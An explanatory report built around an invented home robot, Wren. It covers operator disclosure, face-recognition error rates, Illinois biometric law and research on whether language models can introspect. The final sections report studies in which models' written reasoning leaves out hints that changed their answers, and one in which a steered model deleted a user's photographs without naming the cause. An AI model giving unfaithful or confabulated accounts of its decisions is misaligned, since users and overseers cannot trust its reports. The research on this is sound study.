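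The owner should know when a remote operator is connected, because the owner schedules the session and, according to AI News, must consent to each connection. A visitor does neither. AI News also mentions the lights in NEO's ear rings in connection with remote sessions, but 1X's product page says the rings show the robot's "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)", so a visitor who sees them light up could easily think the battery is low.

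Wren should say "A person is now looking through my camera" whenever its software detects that an operator has connected. A light alone would not be enough. The maker also has to report operators' work separately in its test results. In an invented example, Wren finishes 95 of 100 chores, but operators step in during 30 of those 95. The 95 percent success rate measures Wren and its operators together. At night, when no operator is on duty, Wren might finish only 65 of 100 chores for Marta.

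### Limits that change with an update

Jang and colleagues write that NEO "grows in abilities with every software update". In January, 1X (2026) announced an update that it said would let NEO attempt tasks even with objects it had never encountered.

Wren's abilities could also change, sometimes for the worse, when the speech company or the model company updates its software. Every stated limit therefore needs a date, like the training statement, and the software version. The maker should repeat the tests before an update reaches people's homes.

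Suppose Wren handles 71 of 100 requests with the television on after an update, compared with 58 before (both figures are invented). The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 26 points, so the true improvement may be close to zero. The maker should test more requests before telling Marta that she can leave the television on. Warnings need less evidence. If the result had dropped to 45, the maker should hold back the update or tell owners at once.

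### When to state a limit

Before paying, a buyer needs to know about anything that would make the robot useless to them, such as an inability to climb stairs, a short battery life or a dependence on operators. Deshmukh and colleagues tested an office robot that ran for about three hours on a charge and took about three more to recharge. In a three-week trial with five people, it was recharging for 55 percent of the time they were at their desks. In interviews, 25 of the 38 comments about this were negative, 8 from the second week and 17 from the third, so people did not simply get used to it.

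It is better to explain conditions that the user can control, such as the television, at first use, when people can try them out. Advance warning can also help when the robot later fails. Deshmukh and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which failures did less damage to people's opinion of a robot's service when the robot warned them about its limitations and tried to make up for the failures.

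They then tested what the robot should say while a limit affects it. Fifty people marked exam papers while a hidden operator ran the robot, which first moved freely and then was stuck at its charger. For half the people, the stationary robot announced that its battery was low and it was recharging. For the others, it also said "sorry" and "please", explained that it could not come over, and repeated this with each message and phone call.

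The fuller, apologetic wording made no significant difference to ratings of the robot's usefulness, politeness or social presence, but it affected whether people felt they had company. In the 30 videos the researchers analysed, people who heard it came closer to the robot. Of all participants, 64 percent preferred the robot that could move, and the wording did not significantly change that. Both groups heard that the robot was recharging, so the experiment compares two ways of stating a limit and cannot show what happens when a robot does not mention it.

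When Wren fails, it helps Marta most by telling her the cause and a remedy: "I couldn't make out what you said over the television. Please turn it off and ask again." Wren can say this only if the speech company's software reports a confidence score for each transcript and the maker's software checks that score. Otherwise, the language model will receive the incorrect transcript and answer a question Marta didn't ask.

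## Describing how the robot recognises people

Wren's language model receives only a name, so the facts about how Wren recognises people have to come from the vision company's documentation, the software's settings and the log. A description also has to cover mistakes, because Wren will sometimes fail to recognise Marta and will occasionally mistake a stranger for her.

### From a camera frame to a name

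Patrick Grother works at NIST, the US standards institute, which tests face recognition software from many companies. His *Face Recognition* (2026) describes three technical stages: detecting a face, turning it into a template and comparing templates. In Wren, the whole process has five steps.

1. The software looks for a face in a camera frame, then crops and straightens it. It has found a face but has not worked out whose it is.
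2. A neural network turns the cropped picture into a face template, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers trained it to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for different people.
3. The software compares the new template with each stored one and calculates a similarity score for each pair.
4. It checks the highest score against the threshold, which is 0.60 in Wren.
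5. If the score is above the threshold, the software passes on the name stored with that template. Otherwise it passes on "unknown".

Many systems use cosine similarity as the score. It measures how closely two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

s = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result lies between −1 and 1. In an invented example with only three numbers per template, the camera picture gives (2, 1, 2), Marta's stored template is (1, 2, 2) and Anna's is (2, −2, 1). Each square root is 3. Marta's score is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or 0.89, and Anna's is (4 − 2 + 2) / 9, or 0.44, so the software passes Marta's name on.

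The numbers in a real template don't stand for features a person could name, such as the width of a nose, so Wren shouldn't claim to remember Marta's eyes.

The robot shouldn't claim to be "71 percent sure" either. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, and that their scale depends on the developer and often on the version. In Grother's example, a 2025 algorithm gave pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart a score of 0.41, a strong match on its scale. A 2014 algorithm scored them at 0.56 and failed to match them. "You scored 0.71, and I need 0.60" is accurate, but Marta will learn more from "It was a clear match" if the maker has worked out which scores count as clear.

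### Four residents and five strangers a day

A false match takes one person for another, and a false non-match fails to recognise someone who has enrolled. Suppose Wren works in a shared house where four older people live, all of them enrolled. It greets residents 40 times a day and meets five strangers. Its false match rate is 0.1 percent for each comparison, and its false non-match rate is 3 percent. (The house and its numbers are invented.)

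Wren will fail to recognise a resident 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 times a day. The software compares each stranger with four templates, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴ ≈ 0.004

With five strangers a day, that makes 0.02 misnamed strangers a day, or one about every 50 days.

Residents will mostly notice the times Wren fails to recognise them. About one in five of the people Wren treats as unknown lives in the house (1.2 out of 6.2 a day). A resident has more reason to doubt Wren when it says "Hello, have we met?" than when it greets her by name.

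Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and misses more common. The table shows this with invented error rates for the same house.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Residents missed | Strangers misnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1% | 0.4 a day | One every 5 days |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 3% | 1.2 a day | One every 50 days |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 10% | 4 a day | One every 500 days |

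Marta's score of 0.71 at 7:42 would only just have passed at the highest setting.

The best threshold depends on what Wren does with the name. A wrong name in a greeting is embarrassing, but reading a resident's medication reminder to a visitor reveals something private. The maker could use 0.60 for greetings and 0.70 for reminders, and have Wren ask people to confirm who they are when the score falls between the two.

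The calculation for strangers assumes that errors are independent, so a false match with one resident's template doesn't change the chance of a false match with another's. It also assumes an average house, where the chance of error is the same for every face. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points out that some search software doesn't simply make separate comparisons, and the formula doesn't apply to that software.

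Real errors also cluster. A resident's sister may look so much like her that Wren uses the wrong name on every visit, while it makes no mistakes with hundreds of delivery drivers. A resident who always meets Wren in a dark hallway may account for most of the misses. Voting over 15 frames, as one of the Pepper robots does, helps little if all 15 are equally dark. So "about once in 50 days" describes the average over many such houses better than it describes any one house.

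### Who gets misnamed more often

The same software at the same threshold can make many more false matches in one group of people than in another. In Grother's results for one algorithm comparing pictures of men aged 20 to 35, the false match rate was 1 in 24,000 pairs when both men were born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, the rate was at most about 1 in a million.

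This matters in a home because residents and their visitors often come from the same background. If the 0.1 percent rate held for one group and another group's rate were 15 times as high, a robot in a house where everyone belonged to the second group would misname a stranger every three or four days instead of every 50.

NIST gives a more extreme example from searches of a large database of border-crossing photographs. One algorithm's rate of false alarms was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Some of the gap for East Asian women may arise because the database held more than three times as many women born in East Asia as in eastern Europe, which gave more chances for a false match. But it held fewer women born in West Africa than in eastern Europe, so group size can't explain their higher rate. NIST cautions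 that these figures don't carry over to other databases, and Wren's has only four faces.

Such differences appear even with excellent photographs. According to NIST, one possible cause is that the developers trained the software on too few pictures of a group. The robot's maker therefore has another reason to ask the vision company about its training data.

Misses depend more on picture quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height captures a face at an angle. Wren is knee-high, so it looks up at every standing adult and sees someone in a wheelchair closer to face on. Good recent software copes well with angled views. Grother reports a test in which ten algorithms searched for him among 12 million other people and found his 2004 portrait from a photograph in full profile and another with his head tilted 55 degrees. But he warns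 about old algorithms that stay in use, so the maker should find out which version it has.

Any face recognition software has difficulty with families. Grother names twins and siblings as a cause of high similarity scores between different people, and lists children among the remaining sources of error. NIST's comparisons between groups in the large database covered only adults, so Marta can't use them to judge how well Wren would distinguish two young grandsons.

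The maker has to measure Wren's error rates with Wren's own camera, and confirming a low rate takes many comparisons. If the true false match rate were 0.1 percent, 3,000 independent comparisons would still produce no false match about one time in twenty. The maker therefore needs about 3,000 comparisons without a false match to claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. Eighty volunteers make 3,160 pairs, although these aren't fully independent because each face appears in 79 of them. To make the same claim about a particular group, the maker needs about 80 volunteers from that group.

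### Voices, ages, moods and memories

Wren could also work out who is speaking from their voice or words, or guess something about a person without identifying them. People may call all of this "recognition", but the methods store different things and fail in different ways.

| Method | What it uses | What the robot must already have | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A picture | A face template for each enrolled person | Bad light, relatives who look alike |
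| Voice recognition | The sound of a voice | A voice template for each enrolled person | A television, a cold, a very short remark |
| Guessing age or emotion | A picture or the sound of a voice | Nothing about the person | An age several years out; a frown of concentration read as anger |
| Remembered conversation | What the person says | Earlier transcripts | A visitor who mentions Marta's pillow is taken for Marta |

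Voice recognition identifies the speaker, whereas speech recognition turns the words into text. Wren has only speech recognition. If an update added voice recognition and the speech company compared the voices, "Your template never leaves the robot" would still be true of faces but not of voices.

Grother separates recognition, which means working out who is in a picture, from analysis, which means working out something about the picture, such as the person's age. An age estimate needs no enrolment, so Wren could guess the plumber's age on his first visit. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reported in October 2024 that the best algorithm was wrong by 2.4 to 2.8 years on average, depending on the type of photograph. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that errors and differences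 between groups were shrinking among the newest algorithms. An error of two years is still enough to mistake a 17-year-old for an adult.

Researchers can check an age estimate against a date of birth, but they have no comparable record of how Marta felt at 7:42. The robot therefore describes itself more fairly when it says "I guess your mood from your expression" than when it says "I can tell how you feel".

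Recognition from remembered conversation is the easiest to overlook, because it may happen without anyone designing it. Suppose the face software reports "unknown" and the visitor says that the new pillow looks comfortable. If the language model has been given Marta's earlier conversations, it may answer as if she were speaking and bring up her bad back. This kind of recognition produces no score to log and has no threshold to adjust. The maker's software should therefore establish who is present before giving the model that person's stored conversations. Otherwise, the statement "Wren recognises you by your face" is incomplete, because Wren may also act as if it knows someone from past conversations.

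### What residents and visitors need to know

The table below lists what Wren's maker would have to tell people about face recognition in the shared house. The details are invented, except where they repeat the earlier description of Wren.

| | Enrolled residents | Visitors |
|---|---|---|
| What Wren stores | A face template with a name; the time, name and score of each greeting; transcripts | The time and the word "unknown"; a transcript if they speak |
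| Where | The template on the robot; the rest in the maker's rented cloud storage | In the same cloud storage |
| For how long | The template until someone deletes it; the rest for 30 days | 30 days; Wren discards the visitor's own template within a second |
| How to refuse or delete | Say "Forget my face" or use the app; ask the maker to delete logs and transcripts | Ask a resident to switch recognition off; ask the maker to delete the rest |
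| What happens when recognition fails | Wren treats them as a guest and withholds their reminders | Wren may use a resident's name; "That's not me" makes it stop |

Some shorter, friendlier statements would be false. Wren has to scan a face to find out whether it knows the person, so it can't say "I only scan people I know". The face template stays on the robot, but a remote operator can see the picture, so Wren can't say "Your face never leaves the robot". Nor can it say "I keep nothing about visitors", because of the transcripts. A resident who says "Forget my face" may think Wren has deleted everything about her, so Wren should mention the logs and transcripts when it confirms the deletion.

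A fixed statement can cover most of this table, but whether recognition is on at the moment needs a live reading.

A notice is little use to visitors if Wren has already scanned them by the time they read it. A sign at the front door helps, but the maker could also change when the scan happens. Wren could detect faces all the time, which is enough for it to turn towards people and say hello, but compute a template only after someone says "Wren, it's me". The plumber would never say that, so Wren would never make a template of his face. However, residents would have to say those words up to 40 times a day, and some may forget them.

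### Whether seeing the camera view helps

A robot can also show people what its camera sees. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with NAO, a small humanoid robot, in *What did you hear and what did you see?* They recruited 102 people, mostly through a US university, and kept 92 after excluding sessions in which the technology failed. Participants were aged 17 to 35, with an average age just under 21, and 60 were women.

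The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the robot's face recognition view, its speech recognition display, both or neither. Participants chose six things to say to the robot from a list of 61. On average, the robot failed to respond to about two of the six on the first attempt, and everyone experienced at least one failure.

The experimenter then paused the conversation. People in the face recognition groups looked at the robot's camera view on a computer screen and learned that NAO had not responded because it hadn't captured their face. Those in the speech groups saw the software's confidence score for their words and learned that it had been too low. People who saw both displays heard both explanations. The experimenter told the remaining group only to adjust their voice and wait for the robot's eyes to turn blue, without giving a reason.

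| Measure | Saw the face view | Did not see it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy concern (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.22 | 0.021 |
| Acceptance of the robot (1 to 7) | 5.40 | 5.02 | 0.044 |
| Sense of being with a social being (1 to 10) | 6.71 | 6.17 | 0.068 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.58 | 5.41 | Not significant |

The face view lowered privacy concern and raised acceptance, but it did not significantly affect trust. The speech display had no significant effect of its own on any of the four measures, but it changed the effect of the face view (p = 0.043). The speech display reduced privacy concern among people who didn't see the face view and increased it among those who did. People who saw both were still less concerned than people who saw neither. Xu and colleagues suggest that reassurance may fade as people see more of the technology that tracks them.

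These results are modest, and the participants were young and mostly students. The analysis tested twelve effects. Three reached the usual 0.05 significance level, two of them only just.

They also don't show that anyone understood the robot better, because the researchers didn't test what participants knew. The screen showed whether the camera had captured a face, which is only the first of Wren's five steps, and the explanation didn't cover templates, scores or names. Half of the people who didn't see the face view had no explanation for the robot's silence. The face view may have reassured people simply because it gave them a reason for the failure and a way to fix it.

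The participants' comments give more cause for doubt. One said the robot had gained no personal information "other than my face on its camera and the sound of my voice". Xu and colleagues find this attitude potentially alarming because faces and voices can identify people. They also warn that companies could frame explanations selectively to win acceptance. If Wren showed the people in the shared house its camera view and then told them a remote operator could see it too, they would understand more and might well worry more.

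Xu and colleagues report that an earlier experiment, by Vitale and colleagues (2018), had a different result for privacy. Explaining a humanoid robot's face recognition made the robot seem more predictable, attractive and novel, but it did not reduce privacy concerns, though the researchers had expected it to. A maker therefore can't assume that disclosure will reassure people, and reassurance isn't its purpose.

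Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, filmed visitors to a Paris science museum talking to a Pepper robot that displayed what it had heard on its tablet. This display could make people less satisfied. Eye tracking showed that, as conversations went on, people looked more at the tablet and less at the robot's head and gestures.

Rudaz and Licoppe then closely analysed two video fragments in which people accepted something the robot did, such as shaking hands, until they read the transcript and saw that the robot had misheard them. They then treated the same action as a failure. The transcript gave them accurate information about how the robot came to act, and this made the interaction worse. Two fragments can't show how often this happens.

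This is a reason for Wren to show why it recognised someone on request, or when a mistake has consequences, instead of displaying scores all day. A resident who hears the right name probably doesn't need to know that the score was 0.61, but a resident whose reminders Wren has just read to a visitor does. Tests that ask people factual questions, such as where Wren keeps their template, would show whether any of these displays improves understanding.

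### What Illinois requires before a scan

Retail Customer Experience reports that Benjamin Jankowski, a customer at a Chicago Home Depot, sued the retailer after he noticed a green box around his face on a self-checkout screen and took it as a sign of a biometric scan. He alleges that Home Depot had not obtained customers' written consent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Home Depot Face Scans Said to Violate Illinois Privacy Law* (2025), he also argues that the company's policy of keeping facial data as long as reasonably necessary is too vague.

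The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers voiceprints and scans of face or hand geometry, but not photographs. Before collecting such data, a company must:

- tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data
- state in writing the specific purpose, and how long it will collect, store and use the data
- obtain a written release, for which an electronic signature is enough

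The company must also publish a retention schedule. It must destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data, and it generally needs consent to share them.

People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. Since an amendment in August 2024, repeatedly collecting the same data from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, so forty unlawful scans a day in the shared house would not produce forty claims a day.

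Two cases filed in Cook County on 9 October 2026 test how far the law applies when a robot has cameras but its maker denies recognising anybody. Oberoi's Chicago Sun-Times article, *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face*, reported the proposed class actions against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics. Mitchell Breidinger received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot in September 2025, and Barry Schain received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots. TechRadar's *Chicago lawsuits claim delivery robots collected personal information without authorization* adds that both men say they did not ask for delivery by robot.

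The complaints allege that the robots' cameras and laser-based distance sensors (lidar) take three-dimensional measurements of customers' faces and hands as they collect their food, and that the robots also scan people on the pavement. One complaint alleges that Coco shares data with OpenAI to train AI, and the other alleges that Serve licenses video and lidar data to companies that train their own models.

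Both companies deny the claims. Coco's head of government relations said, "We have not collected biometric data in Chicago," and called the lawsuit frivolous. Serve said its robots use cameras and sensors to navigate safely and that it "does not use that data to identify individuals".

Serve's answer may not be enough to end the case. The Act's definition of biometric information mentions use for identification, but its definition of a biometric identifier, which includes a scan of face geometry, does not. According to the law firm Troutman, a federal judge in another case held that plaintiffs need not allege that a company used the data to identify people. That is one judge's decision about what a complaint must contain, and the companies can still argue that measuring the surroundings to avoid a collision is not a scan of face geometry.

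Wren's maker could not use that argument, because Wren computes face templates to identify people. As with the GDPR, relying on the templates staying on the robot would be risky. If the maker sold Wren in Chicago, it should have each resident sign a release on paper or in the app before enrolment, because a spoken "yes" is not a written release. The Act applies to individuals as well as companies and has no exemption for households, so Marta herself could arguably need a signature from her plumber. She could avoid asking him for one if Wren scanned only people who said "Wren, it's me" and accepted those words only from people who had already signed.

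The maker would also have to change how long it keeps templates. Keeping a template until someone deletes it is not a retention schedule, and a resident's template could stay on the robot for years after she moved out. The software should delete a person's template when she moves out, and in any case within three years of Wren last meeting her.

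## Whether the robot can say why it did something

Marta comes home after dark, and Wren rolls up to her and says, "Good evening, Anna. How was choir?" Marta asks, "Why did you call me by my sister's name?"

If the software passes her question straight to the language model, she will probably hear something like "Sorry, you two look so alike in this light!" That may be true, but the model received only Anna's name. It would have received the same name if somebody had swapped the sisters' names when setting Wren up, or if Anna had crossed the hall a second before Marta came in. The model cannot tell these causes apart, and neither could a more capable one, though its guess would be more convincing.

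The remark about choir is a different matter. Wren's software had given the model Anna's recent conversations, and the model picked choir out of them. That choice happened inside the model, so the model might conceivably be able to report how it came about. (Whether it can report the lasting effects of its training is a separate question, because Marta is asking about a single remark.)

### Four criteria for introspection

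*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its own internal state must meet. The choir examples are invented.

| Criterion | What it requires | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | "I picked a topic at random", when something in the input prompted it |
| Grounding | The description depends on the state, and would change if the state changed | "I am a transformer-based language model", which the model learned as a fact |
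| Internality | That dependence runs inside the model, not through words it has already produced | "I keep mentioning choirs", from rereading its own replies |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as its own before describing it | "I'm thinking about choirs", from a mere impulse to say "choirs" |

Wren's remark about the light is not grounded, even if it is accurate, because the model would have written it whatever the face scores were.

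Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, don't require internality. They don't count a model's account of how it produced a piece of creative writing as introspection, but they accept as a minimal case a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its wording is. Lindsey finds their definition too loose, since it would cover a model that learned something about itself by reading its own transcript, as anyone else could. Marta has no reason to care about this difference if the answer is right. But if a transcript is enough to answer her question, the maker's software can consult it without asking the model to introspect.

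### Placing a concept inside a model

An invented report about an internal state can read exactly like a real one, so conversation alone cannot show whether a model introspects. Lindsey tested for introspection by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changed too. The internal state here consists of activations, the temporary numbers a model calculates while it processes a text.

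1. Ask the model, "Tell me about bread," and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The list of numbers that remains, v, represents "bread".
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. On injection trials, add v to the activations h at one layer, or stage of the calculation, so that h becomes h + αv, where α is the strength. On control trials, add nothing.
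5. Count a success only if the model coherently reports a thought and names the right concept, and notices the thought before it mentions the word.

The timing in step 5 matters because a model soon starts writing about bread once researchers push it towards bread, and it could then infer the injection from its own text. Asking whether the model notices anything, instead of what it is thinking about, indirectly tests for metacognitive representations, because an impulse to say "bread" does not by itself produce the answer "yes". Lindsey does not claim to have found such representations directly.

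Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength, and other Claude models succeeded less often. Injecting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so its successes were not simply due to a general bias toward "yes".

Two other groups have repeated the test on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used two of the largest, and Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied the smaller Gemma 3 27B in detail.

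| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| The same, before fine-tuning | About 40% | – | 42.3% |

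The models can't be ranked from the table because the researchers used different layers and strengths, but it shows how much false alarms matter. Before fine-tuning, Gemma reported a thought about 40 percent of the time whether or not anyone had injected one. Macar and colleagues found that another open model, OLMo, became able to tell whether a thought had been injected with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce this ability. Fine-tuning also seems to hide part of it, perhaps by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts.

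Marta would not explain concept injection to Wren before asking her question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it appeared to recognise the injected concept in 2 of 50 answers.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to her situation. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. When asked about it in the next turn, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when the researchers had also injected "bread" into its activations before that reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. It apparently compared the word with its earlier internal state. A model in Wren might therefore correctly report that it meant to say "Anna", but this wouldn't explain the mistake to Marta, because the mistake happened before the model became involved.

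### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something unusual has happened, but not what it is. They injected 821 different concepts into the models. In 4,733 cases, Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and 74.8 percent of those wrong answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had been detecting the content of the injections, their wrong answers should have resembled the injected concepts.

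The timing of the answers supports this view. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones took up to about 43 words. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but at the later layers it named the right concept much less often. The correct answers seem to come largely from the continued injection, which eventually makes the concept appear in Qwen's reply.

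Even the evidence for detection is imperfect. At one setting where Qwen was good at detecting injected thoughts, it also claimed in 29 percent of answers to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that these models can introspect, because at the settings they relied on, the models made such absurd claims less often than they reported injected thoughts.

Given this finding, a successful detection has little value for anyone who wants an explanation. A report that something odd happened could prompt a maker to look into a fault, but someone who asks why it happened needs to know the content of what was detected.

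Other results suggest that a model's answers can carry some information about an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that usually denied any injection, although its activations showed signs that it had detected one. Giving it a document with arguments that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 percent and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of the roughly 3.17 needed for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this design does not clearly separate recognising a concept from becoming more likely to say it.

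*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) offers a reason why a model's reports might succeed for some content and fail for most. It identifies the part of a model's activations that makes the model ready to say particular words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in a typical concept's representation. Injecting it led the model to name the concept in most trials, while injecting the rest rarely did. On this account, a model can't report most of what happens inside it, even if the reports it does make are sound.

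### Whether noticing is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models are observing their own states at all. In Lindsey's test, only the trials with altered activations contain anything odd, so a model that responds to oddness in general will pass.

The researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often classed these trials as injections. Both models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of trial when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer.

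Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard. A report must depend on something that the input alone does not reveal, and the model must represent its own state as a state instead of just reacting to it. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which could be very accurate without observing anything in the sense they mean.

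In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an internal change can still be introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Their test keeps the text identical and alters the model's activations at one of ten marked words, or at none. The model must name the altered position or answer "none". The researchers score the first piece of its answer, before it has written anything it could reread.

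Gemma 3 12B named the right position in 66 percent of trials, Qwen3-4B in 54 percent and Llama 3.1 8B in 44 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. These rates overstate the models' general accuracy because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Gemma also raised false alarms in 12 percent of unaltered runs, Qwen in 11 percent and Llama in 37 percent. Llama's false alarm rate reached 87 percent when the positions were labelled with digits in a shuffled order.

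Zou and colleagues then traced how the change reaches the answer through attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group, the gate heads, influences whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two router heads help select the position. The researchers took gate outputs from a run with the change at one position and combined them with router outputs from a run with the change at another. The model usually reported the position from the router run. But when they reset the gate heads to their normal values, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the position.

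This shows that the reports have an internal cause that researchers can find and manipulate. Whether that cause counts as "introspection" depends on the standard one accepts, and Wren's maker does not need to settle that. Neither side has shown that a model can identify why it chose one remark over another.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason not to read too much into a model's success at locating a change. The researchers injected a change into OLMo 3 32B at one of nine sentences and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to find which one. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. The finished base model's answers were right 89.6 percent of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe scored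 37.2 percent, well above chance. An injection apparently leaves such an obvious trace that a model can find it without any general ability to inspect its own reasoning. The model's accuracy also fell from 89.6 to 37.7 percent when the researchers injected the change at a slightly later layer.

### Training the report to follow the signal

A maker could try to train a model to report its internal states. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that this training can appear to work when it has not. They trained small models to report simple quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was when the model read a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, most of the reports did not reflect the new one, especially for neurons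 in later layers.

The models had learned to predict the value from something that normally varies with it, like a fuel gauge wired to the mileage counter. Such a gauge would look right on an ordinary journey but would be wrong if someone siphoned off petrol.

Tang and colleagues corrected much of this by replacing values during training as well, and rewarding the model for reporting the replaced value. The reports then followed the signal more closely and stayed more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The model could also report values at new positions in a text, but not for neurons or layers outside the training. Reporting the activity of a single neuron is also very different from explaining why the robot asked about choir.

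The result gives the maker a way to check any report that a supplier describes as introspective. The supplier should be able to say what happened to the report when the supplier changed the internal state, because accuracy on normal inputs is not enough to show that a report is introspective.

### A cause that the model acts on but does not report

Most injection experiments concern a word unrelated to what the model is doing. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) instead used an internal pattern that changes the model's choices. Earlier researchers called it a pain direction because it distinguishes descriptions of pain from those of fear, sadness and similar states, though the label does not establish that a model feels anything. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent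 of trials with this pattern and in 16 to 29 percent with a pattern for sadness.

In 2,880 trials with the pain pattern, the same model never named it. In the three open models Ferrara tested, a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy just before the model answered. With an adapter trained to report the pattern, the two smaller models also did so on every task Ferrara had held back for testing. The information was present and affected behaviour, but the models did not report it without that training.

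These are fairly old open models, but *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that frontier models have inside information about how they tend to behave, though this ability does not carry over simply from one task to another. Still, Ferrara's experiment comes closest to asking a model why it did something, and the results were poor. We have little reason to think that the model would have named the cause if someone had asked why it deleted the photographs.

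### Written reasoning can leave out the cause

Reasoning models write text before they answer, which seems to offer a simpler solution. Wren could save this text and read it out whenever Marta asks why it did something.

Researchers test whether such reasoning is faithful by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

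Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these answers in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share was only 53.9 percent for hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people, a tendency likely to influence a companion robot. These percentages are imprecise because they depend partly on how the answers are classified, and three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

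A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6 percent of the final answers, which are the part Marta hears.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and describes other cases in which the reasoning left out important parts of a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that how faithful a model's reasoning is depends on the placement and form of the cue, so a maker can't tell from one overall percentage how a model behaves in its own product.

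Written reasoning deserves more trust when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that such reasoning tends to be faithful. If Wren's model has to work out the order of five errands, it probably uses the steps it writes down. It doesn't need written steps to ask about choir, so any reasons it gives for asking are less reliable.

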